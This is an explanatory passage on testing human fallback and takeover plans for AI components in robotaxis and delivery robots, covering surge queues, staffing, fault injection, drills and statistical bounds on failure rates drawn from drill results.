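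Slower operation gives a single driver more time, as the table of speeds shows, but it doesn't shorten a queue of vehicles waiting for help. The queue is much less dangerous if every vehicle can park before requesting help. In the example of 1,000 cars, a 100-minute wait at the kerb annoys passengers, but cars stopped in a junction for that long block ambulances.

The order in which operators answer cars also matters. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 waiting cars block a road. Ten operators can clear those cars in five minutes by answering them first, but if they answer in random order, a blocking car waits about 50 minutes on average. Operators also need to know how the cars affect one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so freeing one could depend on moving another first. Waymo said at the March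 hearing that it had created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

**Minimum staffing and qualification.** The nuclear regulators also advise operators to consider keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists, and enough people to cover for one another. They warn that a person who trusts a usually reliable AI may stop monitoring it and no longer be an effective backup. Minimum staffing protects against the loss of one operator but rarely against a surge, because few companies will pay 200 people to stand by for a blackout. Staff on call are cheaper, but if they need 30 minutes to log in, they can't help with a surge that does its harm in the first ten minutes.

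### Searching for the threshold

A test of the plan should start by finding where the component fails. Engineers can raise the load or difficulty in steps until it does. Once they have one setting that works and one that fails, they can save time by testing halfway between the two and repeating. For the delivery robot's image model, which works at 10 lux and fails in complete darkness, the next tests would be at 5 lux (works), 2.5 lux (fails) and 3.75 lux (fails). Seven tests narrow the threshold to within 0.1 lux.

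This method assumes that a model succeeds on one side of a single threshold and fails on the other. A model may also fail at 30 lux when headlights shine into the camera, so engineers should add random tests well inside the operating envelope. In load tests, they should also lower the load again to find the level at which the system recovers.

The same search can also test people. The company can send its remote drivers simulated requests, a few more each minute, and record when the waiting time passes its limit. This shows how many vehicles the team can support, which may be fewer than the staffing plan assumes.

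### Injecting failures

The next step is to make the AI component fail on purpose, in at least two tests. In a test of total failure, engineers cut off the image model's output, freeze it or replace it with empty lists. In a test of plausible error, they alter the output slightly, for example by deleting one pedestrian or moving everyone a metre to the left.

The results can differ widely. Suppose the monitor and the remote drivers together catch all 40 total failures but only 22 of 40 plausible errors. If three-quarters of real failures are of the plausible kind, coverage is

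0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 55% ≈ 66%.

A company that tested only total failures would believe that its coverage was close to perfect.

The tests must not endanger anyone. Engineers can use a closed yard with dummies, or inject the error only into the planner while the independent braking program still receives true measurements. Staff should know that such tests happen but not when, because a driver who expects a failure at 3 p.m. will be watching for it.

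### Days without the AI

A planned day without AI tests the whole organisation. The delivery company might switch off every image model in one district on a quiet morning and see whether its staff can still deliver the parcels. This can expose hidden dependencies, such as a dispatch program that uses one of the same models, or a shift on which nobody has ever driven by hand. Managers should record how long the staff take to gain full control, how many parcels arrive and how many mistakes they make.

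It makes sense to hold the first drill on a quiet morning, but the most important drill is on a wet Friday evening in December, when the robots are busiest and darkness is likely to disable all their image models at once. SFMTA asked for something similar for driverless taxis, including tabletop exercises, road exercises on request, and plans that companies update as their fleets grow.

In some settings the drill could do harm. A hospital that turned off its AI for a day might miss cancers that the AI would have found. It could instead have radiologists read old scans without the AI, then compare their answers with the known diagnoses. That would test the radiologists' skill but not whether the department could cope with a full day's work.

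### Timing the whole chain

Drills should measure the time from the failure to a real safe state. Suppose a robot's image model collapses and its ultrasonic sensors stop it in the middle of a road crossing. The company runs 50 drills of this failure and records how long the robot takes to reach a real safe state in each one.

| Stage | Typical time | Slowest time |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises the alarm | 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
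| Control switches to the fallback | 0.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| The robot brakes to a stop | 2.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| A remote driver answers | 10 seconds | 240 seconds |
| The driver understands the scene | 15 seconds | 60 seconds |
| The driver steers the robot to the kerb | 8 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Whole chain | 36 seconds | 326 seconds |

If engineers stopped timing when the robot stopped, they would report about three seconds and miss the other 33. The 326-second figure is a cautious upper estimate because one drill is unlikely to combine all the slowest times. The table still shows where to spend money. A faster monitor saves a second or two at most, while guaranteeing an answer within 20 seconds cuts the slowest case by more than three minutes.

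The San Francisco timeline shows how long it can take to get a fleet off the road. Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend the service. SFMTA found that reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. At 8:24 p.m., Waymo's co-chief executive told the mayor that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base, according to text messages in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

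### What 300 successful drills prove

A long run of successful drills proves less than people tend to assume. The 3/n bound on an AI component's failure rate also applies to the takeover plan. If the plan fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 drills without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A plan that fails once in 100 uses would still pass all 300 drills about 5% of the time. If the company's robots hand over to a person 20,000 times a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 200 failed handovers a year, despite the perfect drill record.

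| Failures in 300 drills | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |

One failure in 300 drills does not invalidate the estimate, so managers should not explain it away. Drills are better at finding serious flaws than at confirming that a risk is small. A plan that fails one time in ten has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten drills.

If the same experienced crew runs all 300 drills on weekday mornings, the 1% bound applies only to that crew on weekday mornings.

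Drills with one robot at a time provide almost no evidence about a surge. If 1,000 robots lose their image models together in one evening's exercise, that is one trial of the company's ability to cope, not 1,000. The approximation doesn't work for n = 1, where the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, so one successful exercise rules out only a plan that almost always fails. After ten successful exercises, the bound would still be 26%.
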